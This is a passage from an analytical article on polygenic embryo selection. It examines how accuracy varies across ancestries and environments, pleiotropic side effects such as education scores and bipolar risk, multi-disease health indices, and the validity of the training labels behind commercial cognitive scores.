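The same applies to diseases. Suppose the lifetime risk of type 2 diabetes is 19.9 percent and a score explains 21 percent of the variance in liability, as Herasight reports for its own score. If all five of a couple's embryos could lead to a birth, choosing the one with the lowest score would reduce the child's risk to 10.4 percent. If the score lost as much accuracy as the average trait in the 2022 analysis, the risk would fall only to 13.1 percent for a couple of Chinese ancestry and 15.6 percent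 for a couple of Nigerian ancestry. Starting risk also differs between groups, and a couple with a higher starting risk could get a larger absolute reduction from a weaker score.

Herasight sells a cognitive score and tested it on American children aged 9 and 10. It reports the score's effect in each ancestry group as a share of the effect in European Americans. Variance explained is proportional to the square of the effect, so a score that keeps 66 percent of its effect explains only 44 percent as much variance.

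| Group | Children | Share of effect | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 1,985 | 89% | 79% |
| South Asian | 42 | 88% | 77% |
| African American | 1,491 | 66% | 44% |
| East Asian | 136 | 59% | 35% |

The South Asian figure is almost uninformative because it is based on 42 children, and its 95 percent interval runs from about 8 to 168 percent. The East Asian interval runs from about 13 to 105 percent.

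The figure for African Americans is more precise. It is also much better than the 12 percent of variance explained that Alemu and colleagues found for cognition and education in people of African ancestry in Britain. Most African Americans have some European ancestry, which makes them genetically closer to the people in the training data. Herasight's score also uses biological annotations, which may help, but this is hard to check because parts of its method are unpublished.

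Herasight compared unrelated children, so the test does not show how well the score ranks siblings in these groups. If the score weakens among siblings by the same proportion as it does in Europeans, the expected gain from ten embryos would fall from 5.8 IQ points to 3.8 for African American couples and 3.4 for East Asian couples.

Turley and colleagues want companies to give customers plain-language estimates for their own ancestry. They criticize a disclaimer that said only that sensitivity "will be reduced" in groups unlike the "Caucasian training set". According to Klausner and colleagues, Herasight's calculator lets users enter the parents' ancestry, while Genomic Prediction's covers only people of European ancestry.

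### Training on more populations

Researchers can improve scores for other ancestries by including more people of those ancestries in the training data. *Multi-trait polygenic risk scores improve genomic prediction of atrial fibrillation* combined data on about 270,000 people with the condition. It first trained a separate score for each ancestry. The scores for people of African and admixed American ancestry predicted worse than an older score trained on all ancestries together, probably because each was trained on too little data. It then combined each ancestry's score with a new score from the pooled data, using the weights that predicted best in that ancestry. These combined scores predicted better than the older score.

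A final version, which also drew on related traits, predicted better than the older score in every ancestry group. The test included 11,087 people of European ancestry with atrial fibrillation but only 198 of East Asian and 90 of South Asian ancestry, so the size of the improvement is uncertain for the two Asian groups. Because predictions also improved for Europeans, the gap in accuracy between them and other groups did not necessarily narrow.

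Other methods start from European data. *Polygenic prediction for underrepresented populations through transfer learning* (2025) introduces one that uses the genetic similarity between Europeans and a smaller target population, and reports more accurate predictions for ten traits. *Integrating common and rare variants improves polygenic risk prediction across diverse populations* (2026) describes scores that add rare variants, which often occur in only one population. The researchers trained these scores on Americans of African, European and admixed American ancestry.

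Better methods cannot fully make up for missing data. In the 2022 analysis, replacing a small part of the British training sample with people of other ancestries made almost no difference to most scores. The imbalance in training data remains large. For smoking, *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* (2026) used a European sample about 22 times as large as the African one and 9 times as large as the East Asian one. For most of the diseases that companies screen for, we still don't know how much of the accuracy gap multi-ancestry training can close.

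### Parents from different populations

A score can be especially misleading when the parents come from different populations. Suppose the mother comes from the training population in the example above, the father comes from the second population, and each has one copy of B. One embryo inherits B only from the mother and another only from the father. Both have a score of 0.8 millimeters, so the company would rank them equally. But the first would grow 0.6 millimeters taller on average, because B is a much better marker for A on the mother's chromosomes than on the father's.

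The same problem can arise within one parent. Someone with both African and European ancestors has chromosomes made up of stretches from each population, and how well a marker predicts a trait may depend on which population its stretch came from. A company could in principle identify the origin of each stretch and choose weights to match, but it would need accurate weights for every population.

Averages for a whole group are a poor guide to how well a score will work for a particular couple. *Explicitly modeling genetic ancestry to improve polygenic prediction accuracy for height* (2026) notes that accuracy among US Latinos depends on how close their ancestry is to that of the training sample, so two Latino couples could get quite different benefits from the same score. Alemu and colleagues left people of admixed American ancestry out of their analysis because these people's ancestry patterns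 are so complex.

### Why group averages cannot be compared

One population may have a higher average score than another even if their genetic risk is the same. Coop illustrates this with an imaginary GWAS of tea drinking in Britain. If French people had fewer of the variants associated with drinking tea, that would not show that genes partly explain why they drink less of it. The variants could be markers that track the causal variants in Britain but not in France. They could also affect something else, such as concern about weight, that leads people to drink tea in one culture and something different in another.

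The mistaken conclusion about height in Europe, mentioned earlier, came from such a comparison. From 2012 on, several studies reported that northern Europeans had much higher genetic scores for height than southern Europeans, but the pattern did not hold up with data from UK Biobank. Population structure had slightly biased many of the original estimates of genetic effects, and these small biases accumulated because a score adds up thousands of estimates.

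This matters to parents when a company compares an embryo with a reference population. Suppose scores in the parents' population are half a standard deviation higher than in the reference population for reasons unrelated to risk. About 6 percent of embryos from the parents' population would then fall in the "top 2 percent" for risk. Scores do shift in this way with ancestry. The Los Angeles researchers found a significant correlation between genetic distance and the score itself for 82 of 84 traits.

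If both parents come from the same population, the shift affects all their embryos about equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. If a parent has mixed ancestry, the embryos inherit different stretches of DNA from each population. Some could rank higher only because they inherited more from the population with the higher average score.

### Differences within one ancestry

In *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group* (2020), Mostafavi and Harpak studied about 337,000 UK Biobank participants whom the biobank classifies as "White British". They trained scores for three traits on some participants, then tested the scores on others of different sexes, ages and social positions.

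| Trait | Groups | Difference in variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Diastolic blood pressure | Women compared with men | 1.15 times as high |
| BMI | Youngest quarter compared with oldest | 1.4 times as high |
| Years of schooling | Poorest quarter compared with richest | 2 times as high |

The difference for schooling is about as large as the average difference between people of European and East Asian ancestry. Accuracy also depended on the sex of the people in the training sample. A blood pressure score trained only on women was 1.35 times as accurate for women as for men. A score trained only on men was about equally accurate for both.

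One possible explanation is that genes matter equally in all groups but other influences vary more in some. Mostafavi and Harpak tested this explanation and found it fit the data poorly. They suggest that parents' indirect effects, choice of partner and interactions between genes and environment may all contribute. They chose the three traits because earlier research had suggested such differences, so other traits may vary less.

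Customers who can pay $50,000 for embryo screening are mostly well off, and the schooling score was least accurate in the richest quarter. If the same difference held among siblings, the richest quarter's expected gain would be about 29 percent lower than the poorest quarter's. But Mostafavi and Harpak grouped adults by where they lived, which partly depends on their schooling, so the result may not apply to children born into rich families.

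Herasight looked for a similar effect in the European American children in its sample and found no significant evidence that the relationship between its cognitive score and test results depended on parents' education, family income or family conflict. This is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that a given difference in score has a similar effect across these family environments. However, a score can have the same effect in two groups and still explain less of the variance in one of them, if other influences vary more there.

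Monti, Eick and colleagues (2024) compared scoring methods on 1.2 million people in five biobanks and found that accuracy varied more between biobanks than between methods. A company's accuracy figure from UK Biobank may therefore be a poor estimate of accuracy elsewhere, even for Europeans.

### A child born in 2027

UK Biobank's participants were 40 to 69 years old when they joined between 2006 and 2010, so a child born in 2027 will be roughly 60 to 90 years younger than they are. Turley and colleagues observe that a score is most accurate in the environment of the people it was trained on, and that a child from a selected embryo always grows up in a different one.

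Their education estimate, described earlier, allows for this with a genetic correlation of 0.87, and the expected gain is proportional to that correlation. But the 0.87 comes from research on people who have already finished school, and no one knows what the correlation will be for children born today. If it were 0.6, the expected gain for parents of European ancestry would fall from 0.53 to 0.37 years.

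If every variant's effect weakened equally, selection would bring less benefit, but the same embryo would still be the best choice. The ranking becomes less reliable when some effects change more than others. For example, smoking is the leading cause of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some variants may raise the risk of this lung disease by making people more likely to smoke, and others by making their lungs more vulnerable. If few people born in 2027 smoke, the variants that act through smoking will hardly matter. Parents who chose an embryo mainly because it lacked those variants would have gained little, and might have passed over one with healthier lungs.

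Differences between present-day populations suggest this is a real concern. Alemu and colleagues found that linkage disequilibrium and variant frequencies explained only about 10 percent of the lung disease score's loss of accuracy in people of East and South Asian ancestry. Different smoking habits may explain part of the rest.

Better prevention could also make an accurate score less useful. In the diabetes example above, choosing among five embryos reduced the risk by 9.5 percentage points for a couple of British ancestry. If prevention cut the starting risk to 10 percent, choosing with the same score would reduce it by only 5.6 points. But scores could become more accurate if people's environments grew more alike, because genes would then account for more of the remaining differences.

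Comparing younger and older people in UK Biobank provides a limited test of how well scores stay accurate over time. The BMI score explained 1.4 times as much variance in the youngest quarter of participants as in the oldest, though their birth years were at most about three decades apart. Because everyone joined within about five years, the researchers could not tell whether the difference came from age or from growing up at a different time.

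## What other traits change when one score is selected?

Choosing an embryo for its low diabetes score can also raise or lower risks that the parents didn't check, because some of the variants that lower the score affect other traits. The size of this effect depends on how strongly the parents select and how much the genetic influences on the two traits overlap.

### Shared variants and genetic correlation

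Pleiotropy, in which one variant affects several traits, is common. *Personality Genomics* describes a study that found 579 variants associated with poor self-control and related behavior. Other studies had already linked 93 percent of these places in the genome to other traits. One variant, for example, is also associated with heart rate recovery after exercise. *Pleiotropic genes underlying genetic correlations across human diseases* (2026) found that 39 of 45 genetically correlated diseases share at least one gene with another disease in the group.

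Selecting for one trait does not always change another on average, even when the same variants affect both. Suppose 100 variants affect both height and migraine risk, all equally strongly. If 50 raise both and 50 raise height but lower migraine risk, the effects cancel, and children selected for height would get migraines about as often as anyone else. Genetic correlation measures what remains after such canceling. It is 0 in this example, but would be 1 if the genetic influences on the two traits coincided completely and −1 if they were exactly opposed.

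Traits can also be genetically correlated without shared biology if one causes the other, as smoking causes lung cancer. This kind of correlation matters to parents because a child less inclined to smoke has a lower risk of cancer.

Some genetic correlations disappear among siblings. Ogbunugafor and Edge (2022), in *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics*, warn that assortative mating and population structure can bias estimates of genetic correlation. If tall people tended to marry well-educated people, height and education would be genetically correlated across the population even if no variant affected both. But choosing the embryo with the highest height score would not increase the child's education.

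Ogbunugafor and Edge therefore consider estimates from siblings more relevant to embryo selection, but most published estimates come from unrelated people. In the large sibling study by Howe and colleagues, education's genetic correlations with BMI and smoking shrank toward zero within families. Gusev points out in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that if correlations are weaker within families, selection will have fewer unintended benefits as well as fewer unintended harms.

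### How to calculate a side effect

The formula for expected gain extends to a second trait. If parents select on trait X, the average change in trait Y is:

change in Y = (i_n/√2) × (r_X/h_X) × r_g × h_Y

- i_n/√2 is how far the top embryo's score is above the average of the couple's embryos, in standard deviations of the score in the population.
- r_X is the correlation between the score and trait X, which is the square root of R².
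- h_X is the square root of the heritability of X, the share of the differences between people that is due to genes. Dividing r_X by h_X gives the correlation between the score and all the genetic influences on X. It would be 1 for a perfect score.
- r_g is the genetic correlation between X and Y.
- h_Y is the square root of the heritability of Y.

The result is in standard deviations of Y. If Y is a disease, it is the change in liability.

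Suppose a couple has five embryos and selects on a score that explains 5 percent of the variance in a trait with a heritability of 0.4. The trait has a genetic correlation of 0.2 with a disease that affects 1 percent of people and has a heritability of 0.6.

1. The top embryo's score is 1.16/√2 = 0.82 standard deviations above average.
2. The score's correlation with the genetic influences on X is √0.05/√0.4 = 0.35, so these influences rise by 0.82 × 0.35 = 0.29 standard deviations.
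3. The genetic influences on the disease rise by a fifth of that, or 0.058.
4. Multiplying by √0.6 gives an increase in liability of 0.045 standard deviations.
5. The disease threshold was 2.326 standard deviations above the mean and is now 2.281 above it. The risk rises from 1.0 percent to about 1.13 percent.

The selected trait rises by 0.18 standard deviations, about four times as much as the liability to the disease. This ratio depends only on the genetic correlation and the two heritabilities, so having more embryos or a better score increases the gain and the side effect by the same factor. If the genetic correlation is zero, as it may be between eye color and cancer, selection has no side effect on average. But parents who choose by eye color give up the chance to choose by cancer risk.

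### Education and bipolar disorder

The best-known example is bipolar disorder. Turley and colleagues estimated that selecting an embryo for education raises its risk of bipolar disorder from 1.0 to 1.16 percent, or one extra case for every 625 children. Gusev estimates a larger increase, to about 1.4 times the normal risk with ten embryos, assuming a perfect score for education, a genetic correlation of 0.28 between the two traits and a heritability of 0.20 for bipolar disorder. The formula above gives nearly the same result for these inputs. Turley and colleagues expect side effects to grow as scores improve, and Gusev's estimate is a rough indication of how much.

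The increase matters more to a family with a history of the disorder. The shift in liability that raises a risk from 1.0 percent to 1.16 percent would raise a risk from 10 percent to about 11 percent, or about one extra case per 100 children.

Parents could look for an embryo with a high education score and a low bipolar score. Turley and colleagues give two reasons why this solves only part of the problem. The bipolar score is less accurate than the education score, so selecting on it cannot fully offset the added risk of bipolar disorder. And the embryo that does best on both scores together often won't have the highest education score, so the parents give up some of the gain in education.

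Selecting for education has different side effects from selecting for IQ. In the estimates that Gusev cites, education has genetic correlations of 0.30 with autism, 0.17 with anorexia and 0.10 with schizophrenia. IQ has genetic correlations of 0.21 with autism, 0.06 with anorexia, −0.25 with conscientiousness and −0.10 with agreeableness. Education correlates positively with both of those personality traits. An IQ score trained partly on education data therefore has different side effects from one that is not. Herasight says it left education out because education scores predict poorly within families.

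Astral Codex Ten argues that a slightly higher risk of anorexia should not bother parents who select embryos for intelligence, because parents whose daughter got into Harvard would not be dismayed to learn that high intelligence is linked to that risk. The argument is reasonable for a family at average risk. With a genetic correlation of 0.06, the 1.0 percent risk in the worked example would rise to only 1.04 percent. The argument is weaker for education and bipolar disorder, where the correlation is more than four times as high, and weaker still for a couple with bipolar disorder in the family.

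### When avoiding one disease raises the risk of another

Selecting against one disease can also raise the risk of another if the two are negatively correlated. Lencz and colleagues simulated a million couples with five embryos each. For each couple, they chose the embryo with the lowest score for one disease and calculated its risk of a second, equally common disease. The score for each disease explained 10 percent of the variance in liability.

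| Share of people with each disease | Rise in second disease's risk, correlation −0.1 | Rise in second disease's risk, correlation −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 6% | 22% |
| 5% | About 6% | 16% |
| 20% | About 3.5% | 11% |

These are relative increases. With a correlation of −0.3 and a prevalence of 1 percent, the second disease's risk rises from 1.0 to 1.22 percent, while the risk of the disease the parents selected against falls to about 0.44 percent. If the two diseases are equally bad, the child is still better off on average. The child could be worse off if the parents select against a mild disease and the second is severe.

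A correlation of −0.3 is also an extreme case. It was the most negative value between any two diseases in the database that Lencz and colleagues consulted, and the two diseases were ulcerative colitis and chronic kidney disease. They describe negative correlations between diseases as uncommon and typically about −0.1.

### Why selection often helps twice

Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight argues in an interview with Soufi, *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* (2026), that most genetic correlations between diseases are zero or positive, so avoiding one disease often lowers the risk of others. Like Metacelsus, Anomaly gives the example of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, and adds severe depression. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a table of correlations from Genomic Prediction in which the only clear conflicts are between gallstones and either high blood pressure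 or an underactive thyroid.

Research from outside the companies is consistent with this. *Genetic links between multimorbidity and human aging* (2025) identified 263 variants associated with the shared risk of several age-related diseases, then checked them in a separate study of people who lived to extreme ages. For 76 percent of the variants, the version linked to higher disease risk was also linked to lower odds of a very long life. About half would show this pattern by chance if the variants were unrelated to long life.

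The most detailed evidence on embryo selection comes from *Polygenic Health Index, General Health, and Pleiotropy* (2022), by Widen, Lello and colleagues, whose affiliations include Genomic Prediction. They compared scores for 20 diseases in about 40,000 UK Biobank participants. Most pairs of scores were uncorrelated or slightly positively correlated. The correlation between the scores for coronary artery disease and high cholesterol, about 0.22, was among the strongest. A few pairs were negatively correlated, including type 1 diabetes with depression, and inflammatory bowel disease with both types of diabetes.

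Correlations between scores understate genetic correlations, because each score captures only part of the genetic influence on its disease. If two scores each have a correlation of 0.35 with the genetic influences they are meant to measure, and their errors are unrelated, a genetic correlation of 0.2 between the diseases would produce a correlation of only about 0.025 between the scores. Weak correlations between scores are therefore poor evidence that selecting on one score has small side effects.

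Widen and colleagues also examined medical records, which are better evidence. Most pairs of the 20 diseases occurred together more often than expected by chance, usually up to twice as often. This makes widespread trade-offs among these diseases unlikely, though it does not show that the diseases occur together for genetic reasons.

### Combining many diseases into one index

A health index, the single total score that some companies supply, is one way to take advantage of these positive correlations. Widen and colleagues define theirs as:

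I = Σ l_d × (ρ_d − r_d)

For each disease d, l_d is the average number of years the disease takes off a life, ρ_d is the average lifetime risk and r_d is the embryo's predicted risk. If a disease shortens life by 10 years and an embryo's risk is 15 percent instead of the average 20, the lower risk adds 10 × (0.20 − 0.15) = 0.5 years to the index.

The company takes the weights from medical studies, and choosing different weights can change the ranking. Suppose heart disease shortens life by 6 years and depression shortens it by 4. Compared with an average embryo, embryo A has a heart disease risk 5 percentage points lower and a depression risk 3 points higher. It scores 0.30 − 0.12 = +0.18 years and ranks above the average embryo.

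But depression often starts early and lasts for decades. Widen and colleagues also describe a weight that allows for disability. It adds the number of years a person typically lives with the disease, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 for how disabling it is. If this raises the weight to 7 years for heart disease and 14 for depression, embryo A scores 0.35 − 0.42 = −0.07 and ranks below the average embryo, even though its DNA and predicted risks haven't changed.

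Parents can set their own weights if they have the necessary information. Orchid's *A Reference for Disease Impact* lists the typical age of onset and the years of life lost for each disease the company scores. *An open source repo for embryo selection* describes a free tool that converts scores into quality-adjusted life-years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year.

Selecting on an index reduces the risk of each disease by less than selecting on that disease alone would. The table shows this for a choice among five embryos, where the diseases are uncorrelated, equally weighted and each have a prevalence of 5 percent. Each disease's score explains 10 percent of the variance in liability.

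| Diseases in the index | Relative reduction for each | Cases prevented per 100 children |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 34% | 3.4 |
| 5 | 23% | 5.7 |
| 10 | 16% | 8.1 |
| 20 | 12% | 12 |

A couple worried about a single disease in the family would do much better to select on that disease alone, but a couple with no particular worry would prevent about five times as many cases with the index of 20 as with a single disease. An index is more effective than the table suggests if the diseases are positively correlated, and less effective if they are negatively correlated.

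### Did the index raise any risks?

Widen and colleagues tested their index by sorting unrelated UK Biobank participants into random groups of five, picking the person with the highest index in each group and checking the medical records. The people they picked had significantly lower rates of 15 of the 20 diseases, and none was significantly more common. Rates of coronary artery disease, heart attack and type 2 diabetes were more than 40 percent lower.

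Selecting on the index lowered the risk of type 2 diabetes and coronary artery disease as much as selecting on each disease's own score. Both diseases have large weights in the index, and people with one common heart or metabolic disease often have others. The risk of diseases with little or no weight, such as inflammatory bowel disease and a common skin cancer, fell much less than it would have with selection on their own scores. A couple with a family history of Crohn's disease, a type of inflammatory bowel disease, could therefore choose the embryo with the best index and do little to lower their child's risk of Crohn's.

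Widen and colleagues then repeated the test on 21,539 pairs of siblings, choosing the sibling with the higher index. The benefits were generally smaller, as expected, and again no disease became significantly more common. But this appears to be the test that Herasight criticized, and the sample was too small to confirm a benefit for 11 of the 20 diseases, so it could also have missed a modest harm. Among 969 sets of three siblings, only high cholesterol and obesity became significantly less common.

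They also checked 11 diseases outside the index, including bipolar disorder, lung cancer and rheumatoid arthritis. Most had no detectable relationship with the index, and the few significant differences were favorable. These comparisons used unrelated people.

*Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Polygenic Disease Relative Risk Reduction* tested an earlier version of the index, which covered 11 diseases, on 11,883 pairs of adult siblings. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* reports that the risk of each disease fell, by between 4 percent for testicular cancer and 46.9 percent for heart attacks, and notes Genomic Prediction's conflict of interest. The figure for heart attacks is surprisingly high for a choice between two siblings. The standard model predicts a 26 percent reduction from choosing the better of two embryos if the disease affects 5 percent of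 people and the score explains 10 percent of the variance.

### Herasight's search for side effects of its IQ score

Herasight has run two scans for side effects of its cognitive score. The first covered 20 psychological traits in about 5,600 to 5,900 American children of European ancestry, aged 9 and 10. Children with higher scores had fewer symptoms of ADHD, fewer psychotic-like experiences, fewer behavior problems and better sleep. They also had slightly fewer autistic symptoms, but this result was not significant after correction for the number of traits tested. All the associations were weak. The strongest was a decrease of 0.126 standard deviations in psychotic-like experiences for each standard deviation increase in the score.

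This scan compared children from different families, so part of the pattern may reflect the homes they grew up in. Herasight acknowledges that this could inflate the associations. It chose not to compare siblings because the sample had only 736 sibling pairs, and the margin of error would have been about 0.11, larger than most of the associations it found.

Herasight also found that the score's association with each trait was roughly proportional to measured cognitive ability's association with that trait. It concluded that the score is associated with other traits mainly through ability and has few separate side effects. But family background could produce the same pattern if children from well-off homes tend to have higher polygenic scores, higher test results and fewer behavior problems.

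The children were also scanned at age 9 or 10. Bipolar disorder, schizophrenia and anorexia usually begin in adolescence or later, so the scans cannot detect most of the cases that critics worry about.

The second scan tested effects among siblings for 19 diseases in up to 17,661 UK Biobank families. The direct effects were protective for all five heart and metabolic diseases, but only the effect on high blood pressure was significant after correction for 19 tests. For 14 of the 19 diseases, the effect had the same direction within families as among unrelated people, and 12 of those 14 effects were protective. Estimates for cancers and immune diseases were mostly small or imprecise. The scan found no significant effect on Alzheimer's disease, but only 461 people in the sample had it, and most participants had not reached the usual age of onset.

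Such a test could easily miss small side effects. Suppose selecting on the score affected a disease as much as Turley and colleagues estimated that selecting among ten embryos for education would affect bipolar disorder. By a rough calculation, comparing about 460 affected people with their unaffected siblings would find a statistically significant effect only about 30 percent of the time, or about 6 percent after correction for 19 tests. The scan is reassuring about large effects on common physical diseases, but it provides little evidence on bipolar disorder or schizophrenia because so few UK Biobank siblings have either.

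Herasight also compared siblings on nine life outcomes. Siblings with higher scores had more education, higher income, better self-reported health and more satisfying friendships. They were not significantly happier in general or more satisfied with their work.

### Traits nobody has measured

Companies cannot check for effects on traits that researchers have not recorded. Turley and colleagues write that most relationships between variants and traits are still unknown, and that some always will be.

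The formula still sets an upper limit on the average effect. Neither the genetic correlation nor the heritability of the second trait can exceed 1, so no unmeasured trait in the worked example could shift by more than 0.29 standard deviations. With more plausible values, a genetic correlation of −0.3 and a heritability of 0.5, the trait would fall by 0.06 standard deviations, or about one IQ point. With ten embryos and a perfect score, the limit would rise to 1.09 standard deviations. Animal breeders have caused larger side effects by selecting much more strongly over many generations.

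Lists of diseases can also miss trade-offs with traits that are not diseases. Widen and colleagues argue that harmful variants can be common without any hidden benefit, because most of the diseases in their index strike after people have had children, when natural selection is weak. But *Early menarche and childbirth accelerate aging-related outcomes and age-related diseases* (2025) found an apparent trade-off, in which variants that lead women to start menstruating or have children earlier also raise the risk of diabetes, dementia and frailty in later life. Selecting against those diseases might therefore slightly delay puberty or childbearing, which a health index would not measure.

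The least-studied effects are probably those that occur early in life. According to *Heritable polygenic editing* (2025), disease variants may have different roles at different stages of development and in different cell types, and biologists know little about this. UK Biobank cannot provide the missing information, because anyone who died of a childhood disease is absent from its data.

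## Do the training labels measure what parents want?

In machine learning, a model's labels are the outcomes it learns to predict. For a disease score, the label is usually a diagnosis in medical records, and for an intelligence score it may be the result of a short quiz. Ordinary tests of accuracy rarely reveal a poor label, because researchers usually check a score against the same kind of label they trained it on.

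### Diagnoses that miss cases

UK Biobank's disease labels come largely from hospital codes and participants' own reports, so a person with undiagnosed diabetes counts as healthy. *CausalCellInfer*, a 2026 genetics paper that uses these labels, argues that such errors should mostly weaken genetic associations rather than create false ones, because the errors depend on how clinics code illnesses and how people report them, not on DNA.

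Suppose 12 percent of people with a variant have a disease, compared with 10 percent of people without it, and the records miss half of all cases at random. The recorded rates are then 6 and 5 percent. People with the variant still have the higher recorded rate, but the difference is half as large and harder to distinguish from chance.

The argument fails if genes influence who gets a diagnosis. *Phenotype integration improves power and preserves specificity in biobank-based genetic studies* describes two labels for depression in UK Biobank. The strict label applies clinical criteria to people's answers about their symptoms, while the loose one records whether a person ever sought a family doctor's help for "depression, anxiety, tension, or nerves". Some variants might make people more willing to see a doctor, and a model trained on the loose label would associate those variants with a higher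 risk of depression. Parents who chose embryos with low scores would then partly be selecting for a child who is less willing to see a doctor. But the strict label is missing for 269,962 people, because most participants never completed the questionnaires.

For Alzheimer's disease, many participants are too young to have a diagnosis, so researchers often use a parent's diagnosis instead, as the review *From Foundations to Frontiers* explains. This is a weaker label because each participant inherits only half of that parent's DNA. A parent who died at 60 also counts as unaffected, even if they would have developed the disease later.

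### How volunteers differ from the public

People who volunteer for health studies tend to be healthier and better educated than the public. *Assessing Selection Bias in Regression Coefficients Estimated from Non-Probability Samples* (West, Little and colleagues, 2020) examines how this affects polygenic scores. It compares 1,829 Americans aged 50 and over who joined a genetics project through Facebook with a representative survey of older Americans. Among people with average polygenic scores, 16 percent of the volunteers had diabetes, compared with 20 percent in the survey, and 51 percent had a college degree, compared with 37 percent.

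The table shows how much each trait changed when its polygenic score rose by one unit.

| Trait | Volunteers | Representative survey |
|---|---|---|
| Height | +0.82 inches | +0.80 inches |
| BMI | +1.69 | +1.79 |
| Diabetes | +3 percentage points | +7 percentage points |
| Ever smoked | +5 points | +1 point |
| College degree | −12 points | +9 points |

The scores for height and BMI worked about equally well in both groups. The diabetes score looked less than half as strong among the volunteers, so this kind of bias does not always favor the companies. The result for college degrees is so odd that a coding error may be more likely than any explanation based on the volunteers.

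Another problem with the intelligence label in UK Biobank is that only about 62 percent of participants have ever taken the test. *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that test-takers are more educated and live in less deprived areas than other participants. This helps explain the strange result described earlier, in which variants that raised a person's own cognitive ability seemed to go with lower ability in that person's children. Using results from the first visit in 4,749 trios of two parents and a child, van den Berg and colleagues found a similar correlation of −0.54 between the two effects. The correlation shrank to −0.28 when they included results from every version of the test, which raised the number of trios to 9,939, and was close to zero once they added estimated scores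 for participants who had never taken it.

The estimated scores may contain signals of social background, which could also have moved the correlation toward zero. That would not explain the change from −0.54 to −0.28, which involved only real test results. This change supports the view that the correlation came largely from who took the test, and it somewhat weakens hidden confounding in the biobank as an objection to cognitive scores.

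Herasight argues that volunteer bias makes its sibling results conservative. If able people are more likely to take part, siblings with low polygenic scores tend to appear in the data only when something else, such as good schooling, has raised their ability. Participating siblings would then differ less in ability than their scores predict.

### Years of schooling in place of ability

Almost every large genetic study records how long people stayed in school, but few include an intelligence test. Researchers have therefore often used years of schooling as a substitute label for intelligence. Schooling also depends on persistence, health, family money and the schools nearby, so a score trained on it partly predicts those things.

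Emily Merchant of UC Davis says the latest education score explains about 15 percent of the variance in schooling among unrelated white Americans, but only about 5 percent among siblings. If both figures are on the same scale, δ/β is about 0.58, the same as in the British twins described earlier.

Rare variants also indicate how the two labels differ. Van den Berg and colleagues looked for genes in which rare, damaging variants were associated with each label. They found nine genes for schooling and 26 for intelligence, but only six were associated with both. None of the three genes associated only with schooling was a known cause of developmental disorders.

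Schooling can also raise IQ. Gusev's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* cites research suggesting that education affects IQ more than IQ affects education. A variant may therefore be associated with IQ partly because it leads to extra schooling, and that part of the association could change if schools changed.

Herasight left years of schooling out of its cognitive score, but it supplemented the results from its main label with other academic traits and neurological traits.

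### A 13-question test

The companies market their cognitive scores in terms of intelligence. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) reports that Nucleus advertised to New Yorkers in 2025 with the slogan "Have a smarter baby", and that a Herasight scientist said customers could raise their children's IQ by up to 9 points. But the main label behind Herasight's score is the result of 13 questions on verbal and numerical reasoning, not an IQ score. UK Biobank calls these questions a test of fluid intelligence.

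Participants take the test unsupervised on a touchscreen. UK Biobank did not check how reliable its cognitive tests were, so Fawns-Ritchie and Deary (2020), in *Reliability and validity of the UK Biobank cognitive tests*, gave them to 160 people who were not in the biobank. About four weeks later, 52 of them took the tests again. Scores on the 13 questions had a correlation of 0.607 between the two sittings. Herasight uses this number as the test's reliability, the share of the variance in results that reflects lasting differences between people. The other 39 percent would be noise, such as lucky guesses or a bad night's sleep.

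Noise makes any predictor look weaker than it is. An embryo's DNA can influence the child's ability, but not whether the child will guess well on a particular day. Herasight's employees, who hold shares in the company, therefore apply a standard correction:

corrected effect = measured effect / √reliability

Among siblings, a difference of one standard deviation in Herasight's score predicts a difference of 0.355 standard deviations in test results. If 60.7 percent of the variance in results reflects lasting ability, the standard deviation of lasting ability is 0.78 (√0.607) times that of the results. The same difference in score therefore predicts a difference of 0.355/√0.607 = 0.456 standard deviations in lasting ability. With ten embryos, this raises the expected gain from 5.8 to 7.4 IQ points.

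The correction converts the expected gain to a scale of lasting ability. This is the right scale for parents, who care how able their child will be rather than how the child does on one short quiz. The correction does not change how embryos rank or how well the score predicts test results. On a full IQ test with a reliability of 0.94, about 7.2 of the 7.4 points would show up.

The claim of up to 9 points appears to depend on the correction. With 20 embryos, which few couples have, the formula gives 9.0 points with the corrected effect and 7.0 with the uncorrected one.

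### Is the correction justified?

The reliability estimate comes from only 52 people, but the small sample matters little. By a rough calculation, the estimate's 95 percent interval runs from 0.40 to 0.76, which would put the gain anywhere from 6.7 to 9.2 points. But Herasight also found a correlation of 0.647 among 29,879 UK Biobank participants who took the test twice over several years, which gives a gain of 7.2 points.

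More seriously, a test can be reliable without measuring general intelligence. If the stable part of the scores reflected only general ability, the test would correlate with it at 0.78. Van den Berg and colleagues estimated the correlation at only about 0.55, using gold-standard tests to estimate general ability. Even the best tests contain some error, but probably not enough to explain the gap, so the 13 questions must also measure narrower skills with words and numbers. Fawns-Ritchie and Deary could not find a standard test similar enough to compare with this one.

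Herasight trained its score mainly on this test, so the score may partly predict those narrower skills. If it predicted every stable part of the test results equally well, its direct effect on general ability would be 0.456 × 0.55/0.78 = 0.32, and the gain from choosing among ten embryos would be 5.3 points. The correction would then overstate the gain in general ability by about 40 percent. If the score predicted the results only through general ability, the correction would be too small.

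To address this, Herasight estimated general ability from what several tests have in common. It used eight measures in UK Biobank and a different set of tests, including vocabulary, memory and pattern puzzles, in American children aged 9 and 10. The table compares the results, and the last column is calculated with the usual formula.

| Measure of ability | Direct effect | Gain from ten embryos |
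|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank, 13 questions, uncorrected | 0.355 | 5.8 points |
| UK Biobank, 13 questions, corrected | 0.456 | 7.4 |
| UK Biobank, what eight measures share | 0.439 | 7.2 |
| American children, combined tests, uncorrected | 0.363 | 5.9 |
| American children, combined tests, corrected | 0.408 | 6.7 |
| American children, what the tests share | 0.435 | 7.1 |

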